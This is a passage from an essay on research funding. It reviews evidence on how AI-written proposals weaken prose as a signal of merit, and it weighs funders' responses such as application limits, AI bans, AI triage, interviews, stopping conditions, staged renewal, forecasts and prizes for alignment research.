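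Galdin and Silbert estimated from the older data that tailoring had correlated with ability at 0.55, close to the 0.58 that the earlier model assumed for stated reasons. When they simulated the same market without any written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers had little else to judge ability by, since other visible characteristics, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

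A tailored job application is informative mainly because a good one takes effort, whereas a proposal's stated motivation is supposed to be informative because a reviewer can check its claims. A correct account of an obstacle is still correct if a language model wrote it, and the project may still deserve money, but the reviewer learns much less about the applicant. Checking claims also takes time, and reviewers with more applications to read will be more tempted to judge them by their prose.

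Judging research by how well it is written is becoming less reliable. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. Among papers that showed no sign of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a journal or at a conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal, and promotional language followed the same pattern as complexity. The researchers identified AI use from abstracts with a detector that probably misses heavily edited text, and they can't show that AI caused the reversal.

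*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on grants. It compares confidential proposals that two large American universities sent to NSF and NIH with the agencies' public awards. The published study covers 5,700 submissions and 131,000 awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Qian and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of each abstract, then compared proposals by the same researcher.

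Researchers who used more AI wrote abstracts that were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. At NIH, high AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher than low use. Funded projects with high AI use also produced about 5% more papers, but not significantly more highly cited ones. At NSF, Qian and colleagues found no significant link between AI use and either funding or papers. The similarity to earlier grants may arise because researchers use AI more for their safer projects or because AI makes different projects sound alike, and comparing abstracts can't fully separate the two explanations. Either way, reviewers who reward smoother proposals would tend to favour familiar ideas. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), Dashun Wang, one of the study's researchers, raised the possibility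 that science funding will become less adventurous.

AI has also made writing easier for people who were at a disadvantage. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia started using it, they posted 43% to 89% more preprints, depending on the repository, compared with 24% to 46% more for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21 million abstracts and concluded that AI may be helping people who work in a second language to publish in English. A funder that rewards clear argument should welcome this. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who no longer trust good prose may fall back on famous names and institutions, which would hurt many of the same people.

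### Limits, bans and automatic screening

NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. For applications due from 25 September 2025, it limited each lead researcher to six a year and said it would not treat text "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas. The University of California, San Francisco now makes its researchers certify that they comply, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. With only six applications, researchers again have to choose which ideas deserve one, but the limit does not stop them from polishing the six they submit.

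Other funders limit how many applications each university may send. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) cites a UKRI-commissioned review, which warned that this shifts selection to universities and that they may do it less well. A proposal that seems strange to a researcher's colleagues might then never reach an expert reviewer.

NLnet (2026), a Dutch foundation that funds open internet technology, first allowed moderate use of AI if applicants documented it. It received an "avalanche" of extra proposals, and those involving AI were on the whole much worse than usual. In October 2026 it banned AI for writing proposals, except to support accessibility needs. Its experience shows that proposals written with little effort can take up a lot of reviewers' time even when they don't fool them.

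The Humboldt Foundation, which supports international researchers in Germany, took the opposite approach. Its *The use of generative AI* (2025) welcomes AI as an aid, especially for non-native speakers, and rejects attempts to detect it as neither useful nor feasible. The foundation thinks the risk is small because it funds people rather than projects, and the proposal is only one of several things it considers. It also asks each applicant's host how the two came into contact. In effect, this puts less weight on written reasons, which makes sense if they have become less reliable. But it works less well in a pre-paradigmatic field, where an applicant's record is hard to judge, and the question about hosts probably favours people with connections.

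Some funders have used AI to screen the large number of applications. According to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), CRANE used it to reject half of the applications to a cybersecurity call before anyone had read them. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported ten days later that CRANE had agreed to reassess all the applications after a backlash. UKRI plans to start by running AI on past applications and comparing its conclusions with the original decisions. Like the earlier tests of language models, this will measure only agreement with reviewers.

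### Interviews and stopping conditions

UKRI also plans to interview applicants for some higher-risk awards. An interviewer can ask why a problem is relevant to an obstacle, or raise an objection the proposal does not mention and see whether the applicant has thought about it. Applicants who borrowed their reasons will usually find these questions harder than those who worked them out themselves.

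The best evidence on interviews comes from hiring. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues pooled many studies and estimated that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, correlate with later job performance at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. The informal conversations that helped persuade the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were closer to the unstructured kind. Job performance is easier to judge than the value of research, so neither figure applies directly to research funding. Interviews also give fluent English speakers back some of the advantage that AI has reduced in writing.

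A funder can also turn the last part of a stated motivation into a condition of the grant. The invented team working on unproved mathematical statements would agree in advance to stop if its estimates did no better than the plain frequency of 1s. The nearest evidence again comes from another field. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large clinical trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other changes in how researchers run trials may explain some of the drop, but the result suggests that people find it harder to call a disappointing project a success once they have written down what success means.

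This does not show that people who name a stopping condition choose better problems. Asking for one could even lead them to choose safer problems, or to write conditions so vague that nothing would meet them. Alice would have a reason to do so if stopping meant losing her income. A funder could reduce the temptation by giving people who stop honestly a few more months of pay while they look for another problem.

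### Renewal in stages

Staged funding lets a funder judge a project by its reasons at first and give results more weight as they come in. But short stages recreate the pressure Wentworth describes. One commenter on his post would have stopped grinding out papers sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. The commenter from MATS wanted some new researchers to have one or two years without a grant deadline every six months.

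In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied a more patient approach by comparing biomedical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished researchers on NIH grants. The institute funds people for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its researchers produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new topics more often. The institute also chooses its researchers very carefully and supports them generously, so patience may not explain the whole difference. A young alignment researcher has a much shorter record to judge, so a funder takes a real risk in deciding how long the first stage should last.

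### Forecasts and prizes

Funders can also check how well they judge reasons by recording forecasts when they make a grant and scoring them later. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

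Open Philanthropy's staff have made such forecasts for years, and its 2022 analysis found that the forecasts did somewhat better than always answering 50%. But staff usually scored their own forecasts, and the scored forecasts were not a random sample. It is also much easier to score forecasts about whether a grantee will hire someone or publish something than forecasts about whether the problem mattered. A funder that scores only the easy ones will learn most about feasibility, which premise 3 is not about.

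A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested forecasting the value of a piece of research by predicting how much MIRI will like it five years from now. People who trust MIRI could then fund whatever scored above average. This requires a judge the funder trusts, but not a shared success metric. It fails if the judge is wrong or stops doing research, as MIRI largely has. A funder could instead ask for forecasts of several rival schools' opinions, though it would still have to decide how much to trust each school.

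Prizes for finished work require no forecasting. Vladimir Slepnev, Zvi Mowshowitz and Paul Christiano started the AI Alignment Prize in late 2017 and ran four rounds. The first round shared $15,000 among six winners, including Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher who had classified the ways Goodhart's law can operate. Alex Turner and Vanessa Kosoy also won prizes before the Long-Term Future Fund supported them. Prize judges and fund managers therefore liked some of the same people, though this doesn't show that either group was right.

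Prize judges don't have to guess whether an applicant will carry out a plan, and applicants gain nothing from fluent promises. But the judges still have to assess results, which, according to premise 1, nobody can do reliably in such a field. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work unpaid. A funder could instead award prizes for problem statements that other researchers later took up, as Open Philanthropy credited MIRI's early work on value alignment. The prize would then reward reasons after other people had tested them, although the money might arrive fifteen years after the researcher needed it.
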